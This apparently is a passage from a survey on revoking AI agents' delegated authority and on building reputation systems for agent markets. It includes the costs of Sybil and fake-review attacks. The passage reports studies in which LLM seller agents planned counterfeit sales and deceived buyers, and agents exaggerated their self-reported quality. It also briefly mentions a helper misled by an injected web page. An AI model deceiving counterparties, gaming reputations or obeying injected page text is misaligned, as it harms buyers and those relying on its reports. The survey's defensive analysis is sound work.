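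If a firm cancels a helper at a random moment, and tokens last ten minutes, the helper keeps its authority for five minutes on average. Shorter tokens reduce this delay but must be renewed more often. A helper that works for eight hours needs 48 ten-minute tokens, or 2,880 ten-second ones.

An online check is fast, but relying parties have to decide what to do when the check gets no response. If they refuse the request, as MolTrust's system does, an outage blocks legitimate transactions. If they accept it, an attacker who can block the check can keep using a cancelled token.

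Birgisson and colleagues describe a compromise in which the agent's macaroon is valid only with a recent proof from a revocation service, which the agent itself fetches and attaches to its requests. One proof can cover hundreds of macaroons for the same service, so the agent need not reveal each purchase to the revocation service. If the revocation service goes offline, the agent can continue only until its latest proof expires.

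All of these methods stop new requests, but some requests may already be in progress. Zhou and Zhang warn that a helper can carry on after the agent that hired it has changed its plan, and that a queued message can outlast its approval. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) proposes that systems also deal with work they accepted before the cancellation, by letting it finish, blocking it, or moving it to a new grant. If a helper submits a payment at 10:39, its permission is cancelled at 10:41, and the software sends the payment at 10:42, a system that checks permission only on submission would miss the cancellation.

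### When an agent has two sources of authority

Cancelling one grant can have awkward effects when agents share helpers. Suppose the firm's buying agent and its publishing agent both authorise the same price checker, and the price checker hires a translator that another company runs. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) works out which agents should lose authority in cases like this, assuming that an agent keeps its authority as long as one complete chain of grants connects it to the firm.

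| Who authorised the price checker | What the firm cancels | Who should lose authority | How a simpler rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents | The buying agent's grant | Nobody | Cancelling everything below the grant cuts off the checker and the translator |
| Only the buying agent | The buying agent's grant | The checker and the translator | A registry that covers only the firm's agents misses the translator |
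| Both agents | Both grants at once | The checker and the translator | Considering each grant separately cuts off nobody |

The rule in *VERA* is to list every agent with a complete chain before the change, list those that still have one afterwards, and revoke the agents that appear only on the first list. If *G* is the set of agents and grants, *R* the cancelled grants, and reach(*G*) the agents with a complete chain, the agents to revoke are reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ *R*). The software must remove all the cancelled grants before making the second list. In simulated networks, calculating the revocations for each grant separately and then combining them missed at least one agent about 21 percent of the time.

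The comparison has to cover one permission at a time. If the buying agent let the price checker spend 200 dollars and the publishing agent only let it read catalogues, cancelling the buying agent's grant should stop the price checker from spending but still let it read catalogues.

Liu and colleagues also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 13 of them, at least one agent had more than one source of authority. They then simulated 320 cancellations that left a helper with another valid source. *VERA* kept the helper working in all 320, while cancelling everything below the grant always cut it off. *VERA*'s perfect score is unsurprising, since its own rule defines the right answer. The researchers also created the workflows themselves, so the results don't show how often companies share helpers in practice.

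A relying party can check the result without asking a central service. The company that makes a grant signs it, and the company that runs the receiving agent signs a complete list of the grants it has accepted. Without that list, someone could hide a valid grant and make an agent that still has authority appear to have lost it. For a network of 2,000 agents, checking the proof took just under half a second. The relying party does this once per revocation rather than on every purchase.

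*VERA* does not solve the problem of quickly telling relying parties about a cancellation. Its rule would also be wrong for a permission that needs two approvals, because losing either one should end the permission. The rule suits only some reasons for cancelling. It works if the buying agent no longer needs the price checker, since the publishing agent should be able to keep it. But if an attacker has stolen the price checker's key, the firm should revoke the price checker altogether, whoever authorised it.

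### Permission to make contact

In the schemes described so far, the party granting authority decides when to withdraw it. An agent that receives requests may also want to limit who can contact it and how often. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025) separate permission to make contact from permission to send later requests in *SAGA*. They built and tested their system, and note that earlier proposals, including that of South and colleagues, had not been implemented.

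Under SAGA, a central Provider keeps a register of agents, and each agent's owner writes a contact policy. The owner of a copper-price seller might allow the firm's purchasing agents ten contacts. When one of them wants to buy, it goes through these steps:

1. The agent asks the Provider for access to the seller.
2. The Provider checks the seller's policy, gives the agent one single-use key, and reduces its remaining contacts to nine.
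3. The agent presents the key to the seller, which issues an access token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests.
4. The agent attaches the token to each request and deals with the seller directly until the token runs out.

With ten keys and ten requests per token, the agent can make at most 100 requests before the seller's owner has to allow more. A larger quota per token means fewer trips to the Provider but gives a hijacked agent more opportunity to do harm. If each trip takes 150 milliseconds and the cryptography another 7, 100 requests add about 16 seconds of waiting at one request per token, and 1.6 seconds at ten. In the researchers' tests with a quota of ten, SAGA added about 0.17 seconds to tasks that otherwise took at least 28.

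If the seller's owner blocks the agent, the Provider stops issuing it keys. Syros and colleagues write that removing an agent from the contact policy also stops it from using existing tokens. But the checks they list for each request cover only the token's holder, expiry and quota, so the seller may have to discard the old token itself. The Provider learns who wants to contact whom, though it doesn't see the later messages.

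SAGA allows only people to register agents. If the firm's agent starts twenty copies of itself, they all share its identity, and the seller counts their requests against the same quota. The copies therefore get no extra access to the seller, but the seller can't tell them apart, as with any shared registration.

### Finding the source of a mistake

When a purchase goes wrong, an investigator first needs to know which agent made it. If the agent used its firm's login, the seller's records show only the firm. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, recommends tokens that name both the user who delegated the authority and the agent that acted.

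Even a complete list of names doesn't show who made the mistake. Suppose the firm wanted copper prices, but a helper spent its 200 dollars and got tin prices. The investigator needs the instruction the helper received, the material it read while working, the requests it sent, and what the seller delivered.

| Instruction to the helper | What the other records show | Likely source of the mistake |
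|---|---|---|
| Buy tin prices | The helper ordered tin prices | The agent that gave the instruction |
| Buy copper prices | The helper ordered tin prices, and nothing it read suggested doing so | The helper |
| Buy copper prices | The helper ordered tin prices after a web page told it to | An attack through the page, which the helper failed to resist |
| Buy copper prices | The helper ordered copper prices and received tin prices | The seller |

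In a longer chain, the investigator compares the instruction each agent received with the one it passed on to find where the meaning first changed. Software outside the agents should record these instructions, because an agent's own account of what it did may be wrong.

The delegation token that South and colleagues propose can include a summary of the agent's goal and an address where services can log its actions. The summary may omit an important detail, such as which metal to buy. The firm could add a hash of the full instruction, which would let it prove later what the instruction was without showing it to every seller. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, SUDP, that ties a person's approval to a standardised description of one operation. If the person approved copper and the software bought tin, the record of the approval would not match the record of the purchase.

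Investigators also need to know whether the permission was still in force when the order was accepted. *VERA*'s log records when each cancellation took effect, and anyone who has seen an earlier version of the log can detect a deleted entry. But if the firm cancels a helper's permission at 10:35 and the seller accepts its order at 10:37, the log can't show whether the seller knew. A signed receipt for the cancellation notice would settle that. The firm should ask for one when it sends the notice, since a seller that has already been paid has little reason to admit it had been warned.

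## Turning a track record into a reputation score

Once the firm has established that a seller delivered tin prices instead of copper, it can add the failure to the seller's track record for later buyers to see. A useful entry gives the outcome, the type of task, the value of the deal, the counterparty and the time. Chishti and colleagues propose a similar entry that also gives how the outcome was checked, how hard the check is to fool, and any later dispute or reversal. Their entry has no separate field for value or counterparty, so a reader couldn't distinguish a ten-cent success from a thousand-dollar one, or see that all the positive entries came from a single customer.

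Few buyers report outcomes. *Anduin* (2026) puts the number of voluntary ratings on public blockchains at under 4,000 and proposes using payments instead. It uses 157 days of x402 payments to rank sellers separately for each buyer, according to who has paid whom. For 23.6 percent of buyers, the top-ranked seller was the one they paid next. This result is weak evidence about quality, because buyers pay before they see the data and a program may keep calling whichever seller its developer chose.

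Outcomes are also hardest to record for the work that needs the most trust. A buyer can check a copper price against an exchange's published figure, but open-ended research is difficult to check. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that such work needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight. A registry will have few reliable outcomes for this work to help it identify trusted agents.

### The level and the amount of evidence

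A reputation score has to reflect both how well an agent has done and how much evidence there is. A seller with 900 good sales out of 1,000 has a lower success rate than a seller whose only sale went well (90 percent versus 100 percent), but is probably the safer choice.

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple formula for this. If an agent has *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones, its expected success rate is

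(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The formula in effect gives every agent one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a newcomer starts at 0.5. These imaginary outcomes matter less as real ones accumulate. The method is named after the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each success rate is given the agent's record. The curve narrows as evidence grows. It also gives a lower confidence bound, which is a rate that the agent's true success rate exceeds with, for example, 95 percent probability.

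| Good outcomes | Expected success rate | 95 percent lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 20 of 20 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

Suppose an accurate copper price is worth 15 dollars to the firm and costs 12, and a wrong one is worth nothing. The firm breaks even if the seller is right 80 percent of the time. A seller with 9 good outcomes out of 10 has an expected rate of 0.83, so one purchase is a reasonable bet. But the curve gives a 32 percent chance that the seller's true rate is below 0.8, in which case an agent that buys from this seller a hundred times a day repeats the same mistake every time. With 90 good outcomes out of 100, that chance is under 1 percent. A cautious buyer therefore uses the lower bound when it will rely on an estimate many times or can't afford the loss. Using the bound can also change the ranking,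 since the seller with 20 perfect sales has a higher expected rate than the one with 900 good sales out of 1,000, but a slightly lower bound.

Scoring agents by a lower bound puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. An agent needs 13 successes in a row to reach a bound of 0.8, 28 to reach 0.9 and 298 to reach 0.99, and it can't get them unless someone buys from it while its score is still low. Chishti and colleagues suggest demonstration tasks, work in a sealed test environment, or a larger deposit, but say that nobody has yet established the best combination.

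### Forgetting old outcomes

An agent that has changed for the worse can keep a high score for a long time because of its old successes. Jøsang and Ismail therefore multiply the old counts by a forgetting factor each time a new outcome arrives. With a factor of 0.99, an outcome counts half as much after 69 further events, and the combined weight of all outcomes never exceeds that of 100 new ones, since 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100.

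A shorter memory makes the score respond sooner to a change but also makes it more erratic. The table compares two agents. The first has always succeeded and then starts to fail every time, while the second consistently succeeds 90 percent of the time.

| Forgetting factor | Failures before the first agent's score drops below 0.8 | Typical chance variation in the steady agent's score |
|---|---|---|
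| None, after 1,000 outcomes | 250 | 1 point in 100 |
| 0.99 | 22 | 2 points |
| 0.9 | 2 | 6 points |

With a factor of 0.9, the steady agent would often drop below 0.8 through bad luck. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) uses this factor in a simulated market, where each new score is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the latest outcome. Every agent starts with a perfect score of 1.0. The market also shows how many trades each agent has made, so a buyer can at least see when a perfect score has no trades behind it.

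An agent's behavior can change suddenly when its developer updates the underlying model. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that such updates can change which products shopping agents choose, even when the products on offer stay the same. Once an update is known, a registry can give the agent's earlier record less weight without erasing it. For example, multiplying both counts by 0.01 turns 900 successes out of 1,000 into 9 out of 10, which leaves the success rate at 90 percent but lowers the lower bound from 0.88 to 0.64.

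A memory of 100 events may cover a year for a human trader and a few seconds for an agent. A seller that makes ten sales a second can cheat 22 buyers in just over two seconds, probably before any of them has complained. When the complaints arrive, its score falls to just under 0.8. It then needs 230 honest sales to return to 0.97, which takes 23 seconds and, at ten cents a sale, 23 dollars of business.

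A registry could instead reduce an outcome's weight as it ages, for example by halving it after a week. The 22 failures would then stay on the record, but a high-volume seller could still outweigh them with thousands of successes on the same day. Limiting how many outcomes count per hour, or from any one counterparty, would make that harder.

### Weighing raters by their own standing

So far, reports from all raters have counted equally. Jøsang and Ismail also describe a way to discount reports from raters with poor or short records. A favourable report from a rater with three good outcomes and no bad ones counts as half a report, while one from a rater with no record doesn't count at all. But the raters' own records depend on reports from other raters, who may be no more reliable.

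*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes a way to calculate the standing of every member of a file-sharing network at once, in order to identify those who spread fake files. Each member subtracts its bad experiences with another member from its good ones and treats any negative result as zero. It then divides each result by the total of its results, so that the trust it gives to others adds up to 1. This prevents a rater from gaining influence by submitting thousands of ratings.

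The algorithm then updates all the scores repeatedly until they settle:

new scores = (1 − *a*) × *C*ᵀ × old scores + *a* × *p*

Here *C* is the table of how each rater divides its trust, and *C*ᵀ is that table with rows and columns swapped, so multiplying by it adds up the trust each agent receives. The list *p* identifies a few pre-trusted raters, and *a* is the share of trust that goes to them in every round.

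Suppose there are three agents, A, B and C. Only A is pre-trusted, and *a* is 0.2. A gives 0.9 of its trust to B and 0.1 to C. B divides its trust equally between A and C. C has had more bad deals than good ones with B, so it gives all its trust to A.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Round 1 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Round 2 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Round 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
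| Settled | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

In round 2, for instance, A receives half of B's 0.72 and all of C's 0.08, for a total of 0.44. Multiplying by 0.8 and adding A's guaranteed 0.2 gives 0.55. Once the scores settle, B's opinion carries about twice as much weight as C's.

The pre-trusted rater matters most when other agents collude. Suppose A is the pre-trusted rater and has bought from neither B nor C, who praise only each other. If an agent has praised no one, the algorithm sends its trust to the pre-trusted raters, so A keeps its own. If *a* were zero and all three started with equal trust, B and C would together keep two-thirds of the total forever. With *a* at 0.2, their share shrinks by a fifth each round until almost nothing is left.

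But if B then makes one good sale to A, and A trusts no other seller, all of A's trust goes to B, and the pair ends up with 80 percent of the total. If A had made 99 other good purchases elsewhere, B would receive only a hundredth of A's trust. Pre-trusted raters therefore need wide experience as well as honesty. Kamvar and colleagues recommend choosing very few, such as the network's designers, and warn that any who belonged to a malicious group would compromise the system. A registry that uses EigenTrust has no neutral way to choose these raters, so whoever chooses them has considerable power over the scores.

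In the researchers' simulations, EigenTrust reduced fake downloads even when up to 70 percent of the members worked together against it. But it assumes that members who supply good files also give honest ratings. That assumption is less safe among sellers who compete for the same buyers, because they gain by criticising each other. The scores are also relative, so C's 0.18 does not mean that C succeeds 18 percent of the time, and two agents with equal scores could both be excellent or both mediocre. The firm can use EigenTrust to rank sellers, but it needs something like the beta formula to decide whether even the best one is worth 12 dollars.

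### What a single number hides

Some proposals would reduce all this to one published figure. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), an individual draft, describes a score between 0 and 1 that its provider signs and dates. Hood compares the providers to credit bureaus and deliberately lets each choose its own formula and keep it as a trade secret. The draft is meant to break the score into components such as behaviour and peer reputation, but the list is still a placeholder. A relying party could verify who calculated a score of 0.9 and when, but the figure alone would not show what kind of dealings it was based on.

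Suppose a seller has made 990 good sales at ten cents each and ten sales at 20 dollars, five of which went wrong. The beta formula gives 0.99 if every sale counts equally, but 0.5 for the 20-dollar sales alone. Measured by value, only 67 percent of the sales went well. Jøsang and Ismail allow a registry to weight each report by the value of the deal, which would lower the overall score. Even so, a buyer about to spend 20 dollars should look only at sales of about that size.

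The seller also has more to gain from cheating on a large sale. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good feedback scores, built by making honest sales and praising each other. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

A past record is a poor guide to an agent that is about to leave the market. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which GPT-4o ran both the buyers and the sellers. Sellers earned 6 dollars by passing off a poor product as a good one, compared with 4 for honestly selling a good one. When the researchers probed the sellers' intentions, every seller in all five runs planned to exploit the market's end, after which bad ratings could no longer hurt them. Yet only about 13 percent of the actual sales were counterfeit. The paper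 also cites a study of eBay in which negative feedback rose 44 percent before human sellers left.

Another problem is that agents built on the same model may all make the same mistake. Suppose the firm buys a copper price from three sellers, each wrong 10 percent of the time, and accepts any figure that at least two of them give. If their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong together 2.8 percent of the time. If all three use the same model and misread the same source in the same way, the firm will get a wrong figure 10 percent of the time, although the sellers' individual scores are the same in both cases.

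Shared models also make ratings less informative. Jøsang and Ismail assume that reports are independent, which rules out counting the same evidence twice. But if many buyers use the same model to check deliveries, they may all approve the same subtle error. Statisticians estimate that *n* correlated reports carry as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between any two. With a hypothetical, modest correlation of 0.1, 1,000 reports are worth about ten independent ones. If 900 of them are good, the seller's lower bound would be 0.64 instead of 0.88.

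*MiniRep* (2026) deals with a related problem in debates, where several agents answer a question, discuss it and combine their answers. It uses reputation to choose whose answers to combine, and limits the influence of any group of agents that share a model. A registry could similarly limit the combined weight of raters that use the same model. It would first need to identify each rater's model, but neither A2A nor ERC-8004 requires agents to include that information in what they sign.

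### Separate scores for separate tasks

A registry can avoid a misleading average by keeping a separate score for each kind of work. Chishti and colleagues call these scores reputation cards. In their example, one agent has done 500 debugging jobs with a 92 percent success rate, measured by automated tests. A newer agent has done 50 debugging jobs, with 88 percent success, and 30 security audits, with 85 percent success according to expert reviewers. A customer needs an audit of a financial program that handles 10 million dollars. An overall score would favour the first agent, but reputation cards would favour the second because the first has no expert-reviewed audits.

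Separate scores leave less evidence for each. Thirty audits at 85 percent give the second agent a lower bound of only about 0.71, which is low when 10 million dollars is at risk. The problem gets worse as a registry adds categories. Suppose a data seller has 300 sales, all good, and a lower bound of 0.99. If the registry divides those sales evenly among 60 combinations of metal, price range and type of customer, each combination has five sales and a lower bound of 0.61. A cautious buyer might now reject the seller, even though its record is still perfect.

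A registry can compromise by starting each task-specific score from the agent's overall record. Suppose an agent succeeds 95 percent of the time overall but has succeeded at only three of five translations. Treating the overall record as ten extra outcomes gives a translation score of (3 + 9.5) / (5 + 10), or 0.83. Starting instead from one imaginary success and one imaginary failure would give (3 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 0.57. Choosing ten is a judgment about how well success at other work predicts success at translation. For the debugging agent applying to do security audits, ten may be far too many.

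Even a score based on similar tasks leaves out useful information. *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (2026) tested a system that chooses websites to answer users' requests. It reordered the same candidate websites using only a beta score, calculated from how often each site's material had been used in related earlier requests. This lowered the quality of the top five results, on a standard measure, by 2.24 and 3.68 points for the two rankings tested. A buyer should therefore consider a reputation score alongside other factors, such as whether the seller's offer fits the request.

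### Whether AI agents choose better with reputations

Reputations help only if buyers use them well, and experiments with AI buyers have had mixed results. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated a market much like car repair. Buyers had either a large or a small problem and couldn't tell which. Sellers could tell, and could profit by charging for an expensive repair while doing a cheap one that left large problems unsolved. GPT-5.1 played four buyers and four sellers in each market for 16 rounds, with 15 markets per condition. Buyers could recognise sellers from one round to the next in some markets, but not in others, where the sellers' labels changed every round.

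| Instructions to the sellers | Buyers' total income when they could recognise sellers | When they couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | $55 | $160 |
| No stated objective | $184 | $103 |

Buyers who stayed out of the market would have earned 102 dollars. Recognising sellers therefore helped buyers in one case and left them worse off than not trading in the other. Sellers in both cases nearly always intended to cheat, and buyers kept returning to them once prices were low enough. The sellers' instructions mattered more than their reputations. When Erlei and Meub told sellers to maximise the joint payoff, buyers earned about 405 dollars, and recognising sellers made no significant difference. The buyers had only their own experience to go on, so a published score might have worked better.

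*CoopEval* (2026) tested language models in games where each player gains by exploiting the other, but both do better if both cooperate. The models cooperated significantly less when given information about a partner's past conduct than when they played repeatedly with the same partner, and more detailed histories reduced cooperation slightly further. They even cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history.

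Reputation can influence whom AI agents choose. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) had five AI players play 50 games of Avalon, in which players pick teams while some secretly work against the group. After the first 20 games, the two players whom others had described most favourably got 38 percent more team places from other players than the two described least favourably. With only five players, the gap may reflect differences in skill or style rather than reputation, and it doesn't show that the teams were better.

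Shopping agents may rely on ratings too much. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), ratings shifted people's choices by 5 percentage points, while the effects of ratings, prices, product order and persuasive nudges on agents' choices reached more than 90 points. The agents treated ratings as nearly decisive, although customer ratings often correlate poorly with objective measures of quality. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* also found that agents favour higher-rated products, though how strongly varies widely between models.

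A buyer that follows scores this closely depends heavily on the source of those scores. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (Prakash, 2026) compared rules for assigning work among ten simulated agents, some of which exaggerated their own quality. Choosing the agent with the highest self-reported score produced an average result of 0.55, worse than the 0.68 from choosing at random. With real Claude models the gap was smaller, at 8.90 for self-reported scores and 9.30 for random choice. Choosing by scores verified by someone else came close to the best possible result.

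## Fake reviews and how to limit the damage

Most reviews of registered agents come from unverified reviewers. One person can write any number of reviews under different names, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. This can easily happen in ERC-8004's Reputation Registry, which runs beside the Identity Registry on each blockchain.

A review in this Registry has a number, up to two tags that name what the number measures, and an optional link to a file with more detail. The reviewer can revoke a review, but the record stays visible, and anyone can attach a reply. As Singh explains, the Registry calculates no official score and leaves readers to interpret the reviews. It does offer a summary function, which returns the plain average of all reviews by the reviewers a reader lists.

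### Who may write a review

De Rossi and colleagues' first draft of the standard, dated 13 August 2025, gave the reviewed agent a say in who could review it. When a seller accepted a job, it also authorised the customer to review the seller. The blockchain recorded only this permission, and the customer published the rating elsewhere. In the forum discussion, De Rossi and colleagues said they had made the permission irrevocable because sellers would otherwise withdraw it after every bad review.

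A later draft on Ethereum's site, with a sample file dated September 2025, moved the rating itself onto the blockchain as a score from 0 to 100. The seller still had to sign a permission naming the customer's address, an expiry time and a maximum number of reviews. According to the draft, this "only partially mitigates spam".

The contracts that went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 require no permission. According to Xiong and colleagues, any address may review an agent except those of its owner and authorised operators.

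| Who wants to review | When the seller's permission is required | Under the deployed rule |
|---|---|---|
| A customer whom the seller cheated | Only if the seller signed a permission | Yes |
| A competitor that never bought anything | Only if the seller signed a permission | Yes |
| The seller, from a spare wallet | Yes, because the seller signs its own permission | Yes |

The open rule is better for cheated customers, since a seller that plans to cheat can refuse to sign, but it also lets competitors post false complaints. Neither rule prevents sellers from praising themselves. A participant in De Rossi and colleagues' forum thread proposed a separate dispute registry to counter paid attacks on an agent's reputation, but the deployed contracts allow only replies.

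### What 155,300 reviews measure

In their study of registrations up to May 2026, Xiong and colleagues also collected every review on the same three chains, the files reviewers linked to, and data on the fees they paid.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Agents reviewed | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviews without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
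| Median fee for posting a review | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviewed agents left with no reviews without them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The Registry met none of the four conditions the researchers set for a trustworthy average: the numbers must be comparable, nobody must be able to move the average at will with a few hostile reviews, each review must reflect a real dealing, and manipulation must cost more than it earns.

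Review scores aren't comparable because the standard lets reviewers use any tag and any scale. On Ethereum, scores tagged "review" have a median of 4, but a quarter of them are 86 or higher. Some reviewers evidently mark out of 5 and others out of 100, so a 4 could be excellent or terrible. On Base, 730 of the "ratings" are revenue figures, some close to 5,000. Xiong and colleagues recommend a shared list that fixes the unit and range of each tag.

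If the scores measured quality, an agent should score similarly on different chains. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with reviews on both BSC and Base, and their scores on the two chains were essentially uncorrelated (0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement). Part of the reason is that nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BSC, which leaves little variation to compare, but scores that vary so little also don't help a buyer choose between agents.

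Reviewers might have had real dealings but not attached the evidence, so the researchers looked for payments by the reviewers on Base. Only 6.2 percent had ever sent the kind of USDC payment that x402 uses. This test would miss customers who paid from a different wallet or in another currency, as well as services that check whether agents respond, which have no reason to buy anything. A missing payment therefore doesn't prove that a review is fake, but without one, readers have no way to tell that it is real.

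Singh suggests that careful buyers count only reviews with a payment receipt. That filter is useless at present because the Registry doesn't check the receipts, so a reviewer can enter anything. On Base, Xiong and colleagues flagged the reviewers behind 92.6 percent of the reviews with a claimed payment, exactly the same share as for reviews with no evidence. They recommend that the Registry verify each receipt against a real payment to the agent. That would help against lazy attackers, but a seller can buy from itself with a second wallet and get the money back. Ling and colleagues found that such circular payments are already common on x402.

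### How many fake reviews it takes

The deployed Registry accepts numbers up to 10³⁸, so one review can move an average anywhere. If an agent has *n* reviews averaging *m*, a single review with this value brings the average to a target *τ*:

(*n* + 1) × *τ* − *n* × *m*

If a seller has 20 reviews averaging 80, one review with a score of 290 raises the average to 90, and one with a score of −1,600 lowers it to zero. A long record gives little protection. The most-reviewed agent in the data had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and one review of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

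A registry can prevent this by limiting ratings to the range from 0 to 100, but an attacker can still post many ratings of 100. The number needed to reach a threshold *τ* under a ceiling *v* is

*k* = *n* × (*τ* − *m*) / (*v* − *τ*), rounded up

The seller with 20 reviews averaging 80 needs 20 × 10 / 10 = 20 top ratings to reach 90. At median fees, these cost about 5 cents in total on Base and 1.10 dollars on Ethereum.

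Most agents have far fewer than 20 reviews, so their scores are even easier to change. On each chain, the median agent needed only one top rating to reach 90. Among agents on Base with at least one payment that Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median total received was 70 cents, or 259 times the fee for one review. That figure measures past income rather than the future sales a cheat hopes to gain. If a better score brought in one extra 12-dollar sale, that sale would cover the fees for more than 4,400 fake reviews on Base.

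Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with a more robust measure, such as the median, which is the middle rating when all of them are in order. The effect depends on the threshold. If all 20 honest ratings are exactly 80, an attacker needs this many ratings of 100:

| Score the attacker wants | Using the average | Using the median |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 7 | 20 |
| 90 | 20 | 20 |
| 95 | 60 | 21 |

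The median resists a small attack better than the average does. Five fake ratings raise the average to 84 but leave the median at 80. Once fake ratings outnumber honest ones, however, the attacker controls the median completely, so faking a very high score takes fewer fake ratings with a median than with an average. The median can also jump when customers disagree. If ten customers gave 60 and ten gave 100, the median is 80, and one more rating of 100 raises it to 100.

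A registry can also limit how many reviews from each reviewer count toward an agent's score. This would stop the crudest cheating. One reviewer on Base had reviewed the same agent 1,181 times. With a limit of one review each, an attacker needs 20 wallets instead of one to make 20 ratings count. If putting money into a new wallet costs as much as posting a review, the attack on Base would cost 11 cents instead of 5.

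### Whether the flagged reviewers were fakes

Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil identities by tracing where each reviewer's wallet got its first coins. A new wallet needs a little money for fees, and someone who runs a hundred wallets will often fund them all from one source. The researchers grouped reviewers whose first coins came from the same account, directly or through other wallets, and linked groups across chains.

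Innocent reviewers can share a funding source too. Crypto exchanges commonly pay many customers' withdrawals from the same few accounts, so two strangers who bought their first coins on one exchange may appear to belong to the same campaign. An app that gives new users a few cents for fees would link them in the same way. Xiong and colleagues excluded sources that are smart contracts, but they don't mention excluding exchanges, and they report no false-positive rate.

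The effect of such errors can be calculated. If the method flags a share *F* of reviewers, catches every fake, and wrongly flags a share *f* of the independent ones, the true share of fakes is (*F* − *f*) / (1 − *f*).

| Independent reviewers wrongly flagged | Fakes on Ethereum | Fakes on BSC | Fakes on Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 59% | 91% |
| One in four | 65% | 46% | 87% |
| One in two | 47% | 18% | 81% |

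The finding for Base therefore holds even if the method is quite inaccurate, but the one for Ethereum is much less certain. On BSC, the share of reviewers matters less than who wrote the reviews. One source funded 20 wallets that together posted 21,863 reviews of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all the reviews on that chain. Nearly three in four of these reviews gave a score of exactly 70, and 6,295 of them appeared within 24 hours. This pattern makes it unlikely that the wallets belonged to strangers who happened to use the same exchange.

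A rating company could conceivably run these 20 wallets honestly, but a buyer would still be wrong to treat them as 20 independent opinions. On BSC, removing the flagged reviews typically raised an agent's score, so they don't look like ordinary self-promotion. This comparison is possible only for agents that also had other reviews. On Ethereum, removing flagged reviews lowered the typical score by 11 points, and by 16 for agents with a valid registration file that declares a service. Buyers are most likely to consider these agents, and someone seems to be inflating their scores.

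The method also misses some fakes. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets, each of which gave a score of 100 to ten agents. All but one of the wallets then became inactive. The researchers found this group only by tracing the operator behind the contract, a step their main count leaves out. Attackers who know the method can avoid detection by funding each wallet from a different source.

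These errors also affect the share of agents left without reviews. An honest seller whose few customers all used the same exchange could lose its entire record. The same would happen under one of Xiong and colleagues' recommendations, to limit how much reviewers with a common funder can together contribute to a score. Their study doesn't establish whether any buyer has lost money because of a fake review.

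### Why a neutral formula cannot keep fakes out

There is a mathematical limit to what a registry can achieve by refining its reputation formula. A reputation function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of who rated whom and treats no agent as special, and it is Sybil-proof if nobody can improve their position by creating fake identities. In *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005), Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation function can be Sybil-proof, apart from trivial ones such as giving everyone the same score.

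Suppose a network has 1,000 agents, and a cheat wants to match the best agent's score. The cheat creates 1,000 fakes and has them rate each other exactly as the real agents do. One fake now has the same position in the copy as the best agent has in the original. A symmetric function scores agents only by their position in the network of ratings, so it must give both the same score. The cheat then trades under that fake's name.

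Copying all 122,798 reviews on Base would cost about $330 at the median fee, plus registering the agents and funding the wallets. The proof also applies to medians and per-reviewer limits because they treat all reviewers alike, so these measures can only make the attack more expensive.

A buyer can avoid this attack by judging sellers from its own position in the network. It starts with the agents it has dealt with, then considers the agents they trust, and continues outward. Even if the cheat's copy of the network is perfect, no path of trust leads to it from the buyer. EigenTrust's pre-trusted raters also break the symmetry between the real network and the copy, though that alone doesn't guarantee that a formula is Sybil-proof. The drawback of personal paths is that an agent no longer has one public score, so a seller trusted by one buyer may be unknown to another.

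### Limiting payments by paths of trust

AgentValve, a system that Zhang and colleagues built and tested, adapts Bazaar, a 2011 design for limiting fraud in online marketplaces. Each agent extends a fixed amount of trust to others, measured in money. A payment can go ahead only if there is enough unused trust along one or more paths from the buyer to the seller.

Suppose the firm's agent trusts a data broker for up to 50 dollars, and the broker trusts a copper-price seller for up to 30. The agent wants to pay the seller 12 dollars.

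1. A program outside the blockchain looks for a route and finds the one through the broker.
2. The AgentValve contract checks that both links have at least 12 dollars of unused trust. If either doesn't, it refuses the payment.
3. In a single step, the contract pays the seller and reserves 12 dollars on each link. No other payment can use this trust in the meantime.
4. The buyer reports how the purchase went, and the contract updates the links.

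| Stage | Firm's trust in the broker | Broker's trust in the seller | Firm's trust in the seller |
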